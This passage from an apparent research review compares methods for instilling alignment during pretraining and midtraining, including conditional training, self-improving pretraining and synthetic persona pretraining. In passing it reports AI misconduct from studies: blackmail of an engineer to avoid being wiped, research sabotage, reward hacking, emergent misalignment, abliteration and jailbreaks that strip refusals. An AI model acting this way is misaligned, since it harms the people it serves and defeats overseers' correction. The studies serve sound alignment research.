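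| Reward-weighted regression | less weight | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| No pretraining | none read | 53.4 | 53.4 |

Most of the scores vary by half a point to a point between repeated runs, so the top three toxicity models are nearly tied. As one might expect, the unlikelihood model did worst on judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. It scored 81.9, against 89.0 for ordinary training and 79.9 for a network without pretraining.

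On toxicity, reward-weighted regression barely beat having no pretraining, which seems far too bad for a method that gives most sentences a weight of almost 1. The toxicity results probably reflect undertraining more than a flaw in weighting. Both regression methods used batches of 1,024 on this task, while all the other objectives used 64, so they made a sixteenth as many updates for the same number of tokens. On personal data, where all the methods used batches of 64, the gap nearly vanished.

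HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, is the clearest exception to conditional training's success. When models had 100 attempts at each problem, only filtering matched ordinary training. Filtering, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression all equalled or beat conditional training, and unlikelihood came last. Yet filtering also produced the model furthest from Codex, so at least one of the two measures, HumanEval score or distance from Codex, is a poor guide to coding ability. HumanEval is the more credible of the two because it runs the code.

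Part of conditional training's deficit may come from how the researchers handled the tags. In their style samples, the model could write a good tag before every line. On HumanEval, they supplied one good tag at the start and blocked the model from generating either tag after that, so it had to write whole functions in a format it had rarely seen in training.

### Starting the feedback later

These results don't show that the signal has to be used during pretraining, since a developer could apply any of the five objectives to a finished model. Korbak and colleagues tested this by switching their ordinary models to each objective after 50% or 90% of training, which left 1.66 billion or roughly 330 million tokens.

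Conditional training from the start gave the lowest misalignment scores on all three tasks, though the researchers claim a significant gap only for toxicity and personal data. On personal data, the score was 0.0013 with feedback from the start, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half of training, and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. (The paper lists the last figure under "3.3B tokens", apparently a mistake for 330 million.) The researchers call the earliest start two to three times as effective as the latest, but the score with the latest start is about 1.8 times the score with the earliest.

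Their explanation is that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. They called this the fresh start hypothesis and conceded that they had no strong evidence for it. The amount of tagged text could also explain the result. A model that trains on tagged text throughout reads ten times as much of it as a model that starts in the last tenth, and the researchers themselves conclude that alignment depends closely on the amount of feedback. To show that timing matters, researchers would have to give two models the same number of tagged tokens, one early and one late.

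The models that started training on feedback late also had disadvantages that had little to do with unwanted behavior they had already learned. The setback from adding new tags, described in the previous section, lasted for the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter run. The researchers also reset the learning rate schedule, as is usual in finetuning. For personal data and code, the models that switched halfway trained at a learning rate of 0.0001, while the models with feedback from the start had used 0.0005 and 0.0008, so each update changed the late-starting models less. However, 10% of the training budget is large for finetuning. An instruction-tuning project that Korbak and colleagues cite used between 0.2% and 1.6%.

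The most serious gap in the comparison is the absence of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, the usual way to align models in 2023. Korbak and colleagues tried it but left it out because their results were not competitive with supervised finetuning. That was a fair decision for a comparison of objectives, but it leaves a result showing only that conditional pretraining beat supervised finetuning on the same scores. We still don't know whether it would have beaten well-tuned reinforcement learning. The ranking of start times also may not carry over to larger models, as Sam and colleagues' mixed results at 1.7 billion parameters suggest.

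### Settling the preferences in advance

A reader of the researchers' summary objected that tagging a whole corpus and training from scratch looks much more expensive than finetuning. The reader suggested prototyping with finetuned models until the scorer works well, then pretraining with it. The researchers answered by pointing to the cheap scorers and reusable scores described in the previous section.

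That answers the objection about scoring, but changing the scores after pretraining is a bigger problem. Suppose a developer finds after pretraining that the personal-data scorer has tagged every sentence about Marie Curie as bad. Rescoring the corpus takes little compute, but the model has to train again from the beginning. If the scores were used only in the last tenth of training, the developer would redo just that tenth, and could try ten versions with the compute of one full run. Having to retrain from the beginning hardly matters for a model of 124 million parameters, but it might rule out experimenting with a frontier model.

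The reader's plan works only if finetuning results predict which scorer and objective will do well in pretraining. There is some evidence that they do, since conditional training worked well at both stages, and the objectives that reduced misalignment most also tended to gain most from starting early. Nobody in this exchange tested whether a threshold that works well for finetuning also works well for pretraining.

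Conditional training keeps toxic text in the corpus and tags it, whereas filtering removes the text and loses knowledge that the developer can't get back. With conditional training, the developer can still choose a different tag at inference, but the score threshold that separates the tags is fixed once training starts.

### Rewriting and judging text during pretraining

All five objectives work with whatever text the corpus happens to contain. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), a team at Meta, drop that restriction in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. Their method, Self-Improving Pretraining, uses a model that has already been through post-training to supply better text and to judge what the new model writes. It repeats the following steps:

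1. Cut the training text into chunks of 128 tokens. The current chunk is the suffix, and everything before it is the prefix.
2. Collect several candidate suffixes for the same prefix. These can be the original, a rewrite by the post-trained model, and up to 16 attempts ("rollouts") by the model in training.
3. Have a post-trained model judge the candidates for safety, factuality or general quality.
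4. Train the new model on the outcome, and move on.

If the prefix is the forum question with its insult and the original suffix is a second insult, the rewriter replaces only the second, and the first stays in the context. The model is thus trained to follow an abusive passage with an acceptable continuation. Early in training, the model's own attempts are poor, and the judge mostly picks the original or the rewrite. Later, it picks the model's attempts increasingly often.

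In the main version, the last step is direct preference optimization, a training method that works on pairs. It takes the best candidate $y^+$ and the worst $y^-$ for a prefix $h$ and, in its standard form, minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \lambda \left[ \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid h)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid h)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid h)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid h)} \right] \right),$$

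where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\lambda$ sets the strength and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model. Like unlikelihood training, this can push text down. But it does so only in comparison with a better continuation of the same prefix, and the push fades once the better one is far enough ahead. A simpler version skips the comparison and does ordinary next-token training on the best candidate.

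Tan and colleagues also trained models to judge and rewrite text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model initially judged quality only slightly better than chance, partly because it preferred continuations that seemed complete to ones that fitted the context. After reinforcement learning on pairs in which a larger model had deliberately made one text worse, it was right more than 90% of the time. The same Llama model refused to rewrite unsafe text until they trained it to copy safe suffixes exactly and repair unsafe ones. For quality and factuality, they used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the judge without further training.

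Most of the experiments continue training a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model that had already finished pretraining, so they are closer to midtraining. The baselines are the untouched model and the same model after more next-token training, either on SlimPajama, a cleaned web corpus, or on unsafe text that the researchers selected from the less filtered RedPajama. The safety version trained on the unsafe text, and the other two trained on SlimPajama. Quality is the share of comparisons a model wins against the untouched one, and the last column is the average score on standard multiple-choice tests.

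| Training | Safety | Quality | Factuality | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 76.9 | 50.0 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| Next-token, SlimPajama | 76.9 | 49.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 |
| Next-token, unsafe text | 75.5 | 54.5 | 40.8 | 47.9 |
| Judged for quality | 84.9 | 86.3 | 43.6 | 50.8 |
| Judged for factuality | 85.1 | 84.0 | 57.6 | 50.5 |
| Judged for safety | 91.1 | 73.6 | 38.0 | 49.1 |

The judged models improved a great deal. Training for quality alone raised safety by 8 points, more than half the 14-point gain from training for safety. Training for safety made the model less factual than either baseline, so a developer who wants both has to reward both. The safety average also obscures a weak result on the unsafe requests in a test called XSTest, where the share of safe responses rose only from 39.5% to 49.0%.

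The researchers also trained the same architecture from scratch for 21,000 steps, with one rollout per prefix and the simpler next-token version of the last step. Safety rose from 85.2 with ordinary training to 97.5. Plain next-token training on the rewritten suffixes, without a judge, reached 96.7, so nearly all the safety gain came from better text. The judge did improve quality. On ordinary prefixes, the model trained with the judge won 32.4% of comparisons against the fully pretrained Llama model, while the model trained only on rewrites won 1.6% and the ordinarily trained model won 1.3%. These models were all very weak. If the batch size was still 256, they trained on fewer than 0.7 billion tokens of suffix text, about a fifth of what Korbak and colleagues used for a network less than a tenth the size.

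Such models can also score well on safety by writing nonsense. When Tan and colleagues trained the pretrained model on its own single rollouts without a judge, it collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols. It had the highest safety score in the study, 99.5, but won 2% of the quality comparisons. Korbak and colleagues' misalignment score has the same weakness, so they also needed to measure capability.

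The method takes a lot of compute. The main runs took 2,000 steps on 64 GPUs. Each step used 256 prefixes, with 16 rollouts of 128 tokens per prefix, so the model generated about a billion tokens. Judging the rollouts takes even more compute. In the quality experiment, the judge compared every pair among the 16 rollouts, which makes 120 comparisons per prefix and about 61 million in total. The original suffixes contain about 66 million tokens, so a 120-billion-parameter model makes nearly one judgement for every token of original text. Comparing each rollout with a single fixed candidate takes much less compute, but with 8 rollouts it lowered the win rate from 84.3% to 72.1%. As in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer can't reuse the judgements in another run.

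Tan and colleagues accept that their method is slower than next-token prediction. They argue that training methods should be designed for the larger amounts of compute available in the future, particularly if developers run out of fresh text. That could be right, but their baselines all use next-token training or simpler versions of their method, so they don't test whether this compute is better spent in pretraining than in post-training. To show that starting earlier helps, they would need to compare their method with using the same judge and preference optimization in post-training.

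The evaluation also somewhat favours the method, because GPT-OSS-120B judged both the training rollouts and the finished models in the quality and factuality experiments. The safety result and the standard tests are less open to this bias, because a different model judged the safety rollouts during training and the standard tests need no judge. Tan and colleagues argue that the gains are not simply distillation, the transfer of a larger model's abilities to a smaller one, because their model was safer than an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model. But base models have had no safety training, so the natural comparison would be with the post-trained models that did the judging and rewriting.

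Searching harder for high scores also increases the risk of reward hacking. Tan and colleagues combine the safety score with a quality score, which probably prevents the crudest failure, text that is safe but nonsensical. A model that has learned to steer every passage towards safety may also be unable to write a convincing villain for a film script, and better judging would not fix this. For such cases, the researchers suggest training on both safe and unsafe text with a control token to switch between them, which they think might be better than removing the ability.

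## Alignment signals written as ordinary text

The methods described so far all begin by scoring text. A developer can also describe the preferred behavior in words and add that text to the corpus, either as articles about AI systems that behave well or as comments on the pages the model reads. Maini and colleagues did some of this by rewriting harmful pages and adding lessons in moral education. The model learns to predict the new text like any other, and the developer hopes it will learn to expect the same behavior from an AI assistant.

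A base model's expectations about how AIs behave matter because the model imitates whatever character the prompt describes. If a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant" and describes a dilemma, the model continues with what its training text makes likely for such a character. That text includes novels in which the ship's computer turns on the crew, and research papers about systems that deceive their developers. If most of the AIs in it behave badly, the model may predict bad behaviour for itself, an effect researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

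Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They call the tendency an alignment prior, meaning the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when prompted to act as a particular persona.

### Adding articles about AI systems

The experiment compared 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to train them on the test format.

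Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote 4,174 test questions based on writings about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either build it to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. For the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts, other language models then wrote about 2,800 training documents per question in which an AI takes the aligned action in a similar situation, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents imitate news reports, research papers, lectures and film plots, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. No documents were written for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook.

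One model's training data included the aligned documents and another's included the misaligned ones, in each case at about 1% of all tokens. That is around two million tokens for every article question, so the held-out textbook questions are the fairer test. A third model was trained without synthetic documents. It also saw almost no text about AI, because a keyword filter had removed the 9.3% of pretraining documents that contained names such as HAL 9000 or paired a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous".

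Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only late in training. Some received 500 million tokens of them during midtraining. Others finished midtraining normally and then trained on a further billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training, and the post-trained models' average score on seven capability tests. The post-trained figures are for prompts without a system prompt (a standing instruction that a developer can put before a conversation).

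| Text about AI in training | Base, article questions | Base, held-out questions | Post-trained, article | Post-trained, held-out | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 | 49 |
| Filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 | 48 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 | 46 |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 | 48 |
| Misaligned, final billion tokens | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 | 49 |
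| Aligned documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 | 45 |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 22 | 47 |
| Aligned, final billion tokens | 1 | 1 | 15 | 13 | 47 |

Among the base models, adding aligned documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while filtering out bad examples cut them only to 31%. The aligned documents worked about as well on the held-out questions. Misaligned documents had a weaker effect when they were included throughout training, raising the rate by six percentage points on the article questions and not at all on the held-out ones.

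The 45% baseline is close to chance. Tice and colleagues presented every question in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50%, as does one that guesses. A model that guessed on nine questions out of ten and chose the aligned action on the tenth would score 45%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models learning what the questions are about. That can't be the whole explanation, because the late misaligned documents raised the rate to 67% and 74%, well above chance.

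### What post-training leaves

All the models then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by direct preference optimization. The gap between the baseline and the model trained with aligned documents throughout shrank from 36 points to 22. The aligned model got slightly worse, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues blame a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which dealt with toxic or dangerous requests, and their documents, which dealt with deception and power-seeking. With a system prompt to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the aligned model's rate fell back to 9%, compared with 34% for the baseline with the same prompt.

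The model that read misaligned documents throughout produced the strangest result. It began post-training worse than the baseline but finished better, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to correct, as Li and colleagues found for toxic text. However, the model had already improved sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while still reading misaligned documents at the same rate. Correction in post-training can't explain that improvement, and the researchers say they have no clear explanation. They had the resources for only one run of each kind, so the result may be chance variation between runs.

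When the misaligned documents came late, the models ended up above the baseline, as expected. The best time to add aligned documents depends on whether one measures before or after post-training. Before post-training, adding them in the final billion tokens had by far the largest effect. After post-training, the results fit no simple rule that earlier or later is better. The model with aligned documents throughout did best, at 13%, the final-billion version was close behind at 15%, and the midtraining version was clearly worse at 24%.

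The near-tie is still useful in practice, because a developer can train a finished base model on a billion more tokens, check the result and try again without repeating all of pretraining.

Average capability scores fell by at most four points, but the drop varied between tests. Training with aligned documents throughout lowered the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 85% to 74%, and the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 66% to 55%. A model trained with both the same documents and filtering scored 84% and 66% on those tests, so the documents alone probably didn't cause the drop, though that model did worse on school mathematics. With one run per condition, it is hard to tell whether differences of this size are real or noise.

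Tice and colleagues continued training the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python conversations, and the misalignment rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them. If pretraining pulled models back the way Ji and colleagues describe, the baseline model's rate should have drifted from 35% towards its earlier 45%. This is some evidence against the elastic effect, at least for benign training of this kind. Finetuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports made the models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This happened regardless of the pretraining data, and the aligned documents gave no consistent protection.

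### From chosen answers to conduct

A model that picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question may still do the wrong thing when it has to act. The test does detect badly misaligned models, since the models with emergent misalignment, which gave harmful answers in free text, also chose many more misaligned options. It is less clear whether the test can distinguish a well-behaved model from one that merely recognises the approved answer.

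The comparison models in Tice and colleagues' appendix add to the doubt. OLMo 3 7B, an open model of about the same size trained without their documents, chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, close to the 13% for their best unfiltered model. OLMo 2 7B did slightly better than that model when both were given the helpful, honest and harmless prompt (8% against 9%). The OLMo models are far more capable, with average scores of 64 and 66 on the capability tests. A stronger model with ordinary training may already be able to identify which option is expected, so the documents would have less to improve.

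In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a direct test of this on a larger scale. The researchers, led by Korbak, who also worked on conditional training, used a base model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model whose parameter count is not public. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, trained another on the same number of tokens of the misaligned ones, and left a third unchanged. All three copies then received supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, but no safety training, which might have blurred the comparison.

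On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though all scored much better than the 6.9-billion-parameter models and the gaps between them were smaller. In chat, this order did not hold. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents performed similarly on five of seven tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better on a test of blackmail, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of hard trade-offs involving human well-being. In agentic tests, where the model takes a series of actions with tools, the averages did not differ significantly.

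With either set of documents, the model did at least as well on every chat test as it did without them. If stories of AI misconduct help as much as stories of good conduct, the model probably isn't copying the characters. OpenAI suggests that the documents make alignment more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in reinforcement learning. It also raises the less comfortable possibility that training on a lot of text about AI safety research makes the model better at detecting when it is being tested. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

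The result is weaker evidence against using such documents in pretraining proper, because they were added late and in modest quantity, and the researchers say that earlier or larger interventions might last better. It is strong evidence against interpreting the drop from 45% to 9% as a drop in misconduct, because the effect appeared on the questions most similar to the documents and faded as the tests became more like what a deployed model would do.

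### A persona with its own token

Tice and colleagues' documents describe AI systems in the third person. In a side experiment, they instead wrote 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token, then told the model in the prompt that it was that character. The model chose fewer misaligned actions than the unfiltered baseline. But it had also trained on filtered text, which by itself reduces misaligned choices, so the stories may have contributed little.

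Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a paper from August 2026, built a whole method around such a character. They start from the hypothesis that a base model learns to simulate many personas, each with its own traits and values, and that post-training selects and blends some of these to make the assistant. A simple way to write the idea is

$$p(a \mid s, \text{assistant}) = \sum_k p(k \mid \text{assistant})\; p(a \mid s, k),$$

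where $s$ is a situation, $a$ an action and $k$ a persona the model has learned. Aligned articles may shift the weights $p(k \mid \text{assistant})$ towards better-behaved characters. Synthetic persona pretraining adds a new $k$ with known values and relies on post-training to give it most of the weight.

The values come from a constitution, a written set of numbered articles. Minder and colleagues used Maini and colleagues' classifier to find harmful documents in 500 billion tokens of text, or about 500 million documents. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, wrote a short first-person reflection on each harmful document and on an equal amount of harmless text, so that the persona wouldn't appear only alongside harmful text. The reflections covered about 10% of documents. They average 53 tokens and add only 0.55% to the training text.

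Each reflection sits at a random point in its document and responds only to what comes before it. On the forum page from the earlier sections, the model might read the insult, then a special assistant token, then something like "I would not mock a beginner for asking. Article 3 asks me to treat people with respect," and then the rest of the page. (The wording and the article number are invented.) The model trains on the page and the reflection alike, but the loss leaves out the assistant token:

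$$\sum_{t \notin \mathcal{A}} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of positions that hold an assistant token.

Leaving the token out of the training loss means the model isn't trained to produce it, so it has no trained tendency to interrupt a web page with a reflection. The model only learns what to write after the token, which the chat format used in post-training later supplies before every answer. In conditional training, the model also learns to predict the tags, which is why Korbak and colleagues had to block unwanted ones during generation.

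The experiment is unusually well controlled. Every model got the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with answers the Qwen model had written in the persona's style, so the ordinary baseline also learned to reflect on values, but later. A filtered baseline had the harmful documents in its input but was not trained to predict them. Another model was given the reflections only in midtraining, but it trained on exactly the same set of tokens as the model given them from the start. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of timing, which Korbak and colleagues' study of start times did not do because an earlier start also meant more tagged text.

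Minder and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion. They tested knowledge of the constitution with four-choice questions, and broader values with two-choice dilemmas that training had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report the fabrication or hide it so that patients keep the drug.

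At the larger scale, the model trained with reflections from the beginning was 19 points better on the dilemmas and 14 points better on the harder constitution questions than the model given them only in midtraining. At the smaller scale, the gaps were about 4 and 7 points. The model with early reflections was 18 points better than the ordinary baseline on the dilemmas, so adding reflections only in midtraining did not improve results on that test. Early reflections also changed the values the model ranked highest from learning and creativity to truthfulness and justice.

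The growth from one scale to the next is encouraging, but the researchers tested only two scales and increased parameters and tokens together, so their effects can't be separated. The finding also seems hard to reconcile with Tice and colleagues' success with documents introduced late in training. One possible explanation is that those documents covered the same kinds of situation as the test questions, so late exposure could supply the answers. The dilemmas required the model to apply values to new situations, which may take longer exposure.

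Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer, fits that explanation. Post-training included examples of refusing harmful requests, so resisting jailbreaks was close to what the model had been trained to do. Every version trained with reflections had a lower attack success rate than the baselines across eight sets of attacks, and adding reflections only in midtraining worked at least as well as starting early.

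In tests with the smaller model, the recipe left the constitution score close to the baseline's when the reflections were written in the third person or replaced with plain summaries. The same happened when the reflections were kept but the model was no longer trained to predict the harmful documents around them. This last result favours keeping bad text over deleting it, since the model seems to have gained from learning the harmful passage and the response to it together.

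### What the assistant token switches

The persona's values carried over to the finished assistant only when the post-training answers were written in the persona's style, a link Minder and colleagues call persona binding. When they replaced those answers with the original ones from the source datasets, early reflections lost their special advantage on the dilemmas. The binding depends mainly on the style of the answers, and using the same assistant token in post-training as in pretraining made little difference.

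Some of what the model learned in pretraining carried over even without matching examples in post-training. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a given article of the constitution, then asked questions that called for that article. Averaged over five articles, the model with early reflections still cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while the baseline never cited it.

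Minder and colleagues replaced the token with the ordinary word "assistant" in the finished models' chat format. The models lost their resistance to jailbreaks, but their answers barely changed on the dilemmas and constitution questions, which measure the models' values. The baselines, which had seen no reflections in pretraining, lost their refusals too. They had seen the token only in post-training, so post-training must have tied refusal to it.

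Abliteration, a second intervention, had a similar effect. It removes the direction associated with refusing from a model's activations. This destroyed jailbreak resistance in every model, but the models with early reflections still scored higher on values. Minder and colleagues conclude that values lie deeper than refusals. That may be right, but they measured the two differently. For jailbreaks, the model had to write an answer, and one bad answer in five attempts counted as a failure. For values, they compared the probabilities the model gave to fixed options, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. A change in the chat format could easily change the written answers without changing which option the model prefers.

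For a developer, the brittleness is the more pressing problem, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer controls the chat format and can leave the token out.

Using the name Claude in a prompt can similarly change how closely Anthropic's own models keep to their trained character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research in a fictional scenario far more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, even after training on documents about Claude's character.

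### When later training points elsewhere

Post-training cannot cover every situation, so developers hope that earlier training text will fill the gaps. Chloe Li and others introduced Model Spec Midtraining for this purpose in 2026. Between pretraining and finetuning, the model is trained on documents about its specification, which describes how the developer wants it to behave. The finetuning examples may fit several motives equally well, and the documents steer the model towards the intended one. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues confirm that this can work but also show that it is easily undone.

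The main experiment is set in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. It can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which among other things favours qualified crews that have had less work. One model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on the same amount about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest bid led to the same crew. When the two later led to different crews, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. These figures are for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters.

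Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, 2% of the set, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model went from following the charter 90% of the time to 13%, and the profit model's preference for profit fell from 92% to 46%. The new examples contained well under a thousandth as many tokens as the documents whose effect they weakened.

This is less like a drop of poison in a well than it first appears. The other 98% of the examples favoured neither motive, so all the evidence about which one the developer wanted came from the 164, and they were unanimous. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the charter, and each conflicting example is nine times as likely under the profit motive. The odds after $n$ examples are

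$$\frac{p(\text{charter} \mid n)}{p(\text{profit} \mid n)} = 9 \times \left(\frac{1}{9}\right)^{n},$$

so two examples are enough to reverse them. Finetuning isn't exact Bayesian updating, but the arithmetic shows why a motive learned from description may give way quickly to a demonstration. In a fairer contest, where 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit, both midtrained motives still weakened.

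More worryingly, conversation did not reveal the change. The charter model that had switched to profit could correctly describe the charter's clauses and endorsed them about as often as the model that still followed the charter, so a developer who relied on interviews would have passed both.

Models also often failed to apply rules that the documents described but finetuning left out. In another version, all the finetuning examples followed the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air applied the other two 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In a separate test with a fictional programming language called Python 4, finetuning on some of the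 language's rules made the models less likely to apply the rest.

The effect of the charter documents also depended on the training method. They raised charter-following in a Gemma 4 model by 34% with supervised finetuning on ambiguous examples, but by 8% with reinforcement learning on the same kind of task and no written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheaper crew.

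The best evidence on the other side comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who measured actions. In their blackmail test, an AI learns from company emails that the engineer about to wipe it is having an affair. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, where models trained on the documents stayed ahead of one that was not. Stories had failed in Tice and colleagues' much smaller models, which may have been too weak to apply a story to a different kind of situation.

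That reinforcement learning, however, rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, and most of the effect vanished. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their documents would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating. Together with the dispatch experiments, this suggests that written values last when later training supports them or does not conflict with them, and that even a small amount of training that rewards something else overrides them.

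Later training can erase the effect of such documents even when it is unrelated to them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked good AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison favours the documents because they supplied 27 times as many training tokens. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

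Values taught from the beginning of pretraining lasted somewhat better. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, all of them got worse on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, but the models with early reflections stayed ahead. Early reflections did not protect refusals in the same way, and the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data kept the rate at about 2% for every model, including those that had not been trained on reflections in pretraining.

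## How a model learns separate modes of generation

An ordinary pretraining corpus puts encyclopedia articles next to forum threads without labelling either. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out from the text so far what kind of document it is reading. If $h$ stands for the text so far, $w$ for the next token and $f$ for the source, the prediction is a mixture:

$$p(w \mid h) = \sum_{f} p(w \mid h, f)\; p(f \mid h).$$

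The first factor is the probability of the next token in each source, and the second is the model's estimate of how likely each source is. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Steerable by Design* to explain what a tag does. If the developer supplies $f$, the model predicts with $p(w \mid h, f)$ and doesn't need to estimate the source. Otherwise, whoever writes the context controls the estimate, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can put the model into a Reddit mode.

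Suppose half the corpus comes from an encyclopedia and half from a forum. The next sentence is an insult with probability 0.001 in the encyclopedia and 0.1 in the forum. A prompt opens with a formal sentence that is nine times as likely in the encyclopedia, so the odds are 9 to 1 that the prompt comes from the encyclopedia. Each casual sentence that follows is four times as likely in the forum, so it divides those odds by four.

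| Casual sentences so far | Probability of encyclopedia | Insult next, no tag | Insult next, "encyclopedia" tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.064 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.088 | 0.001 |

Without a tag, three casual sentences make an insult eight times as likely. The last column stays flat only because the example gives each source a fixed rate of insults. In a real model, the first factor also depends on the context, and the training data contains very few encyclopedia articles that turn chatty, so the formula doesn't guarantee that a tag will keep working in that case.

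The idea that language models infer a hidden source is older than its use for control. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) used it in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In their account, a model learns to infer what a document is about by learning to predict long, coherent documents, and it uses the same ability to infer what the examples in a prompt have in common. They proved that in-context learning can arise this way for a simplified kind of text, and reproduced the effect in small models trained on synthetic data.

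*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a real model selects the single most probable source instead of averaging over sources as the formula does. In the example, the chance of an insult would then stay at 0.001 after one casual sentence and jump to 0.1 after the second. This would be worse for a developer worried about mode switching, because there would be no gradual warning in the text.

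### Web addresses as tags

Every page in a web crawl already has a label, its address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, short for metadata conditioning then cooldown, which puts the name of the website in front of each document for the first 90% of training. The loss excludes the name, because early tests suggested that training the model to predict addresses slightly hurt performance. The last 10% of training uses plain documents so that the finished model also works without the names.

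The MeCo experiments used models of 600 million, 1.6 billion and 3 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens, and one of 8 billion trained on 80 billion tokens. At 1.6 billion parameters, the MeCo model averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests and the ordinary model 55.7%. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, which is the basis for the claim that MeCo needs 33% less data. The saving is large even though the improvement is small, because an ordinary model at this stage gains only one point from 80 billion extra tokens.

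The gains at the other sizes were between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Half of the one-point gain came from a single test, OpenBookQA, and three of the ten scores fell. Gao and colleagues had the budget for only one run of each kind. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of ordinary training on three different sets of data, and the average score varied by about 0.1 points. But runs that share the first 90% of their training will resemble each other, so the true noise is probably larger.

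The researchers could also use the addresses to choose a mode. They repeated Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test and started the model from the address of the English Wikipedia. This reduced the samples' toxicity severalfold, according to the researchers. It worked on the ordinary model too, presumably because Wikipedia's address appears often enough in web pages, but it worked better on the MeCo model. Nobody had scored the training text for toxicity, but the model had learned Wikipedia's style, and Wikipedia's text is rarely insulting. The control still worked after the 16 billion tokens of plain text at the end of training.

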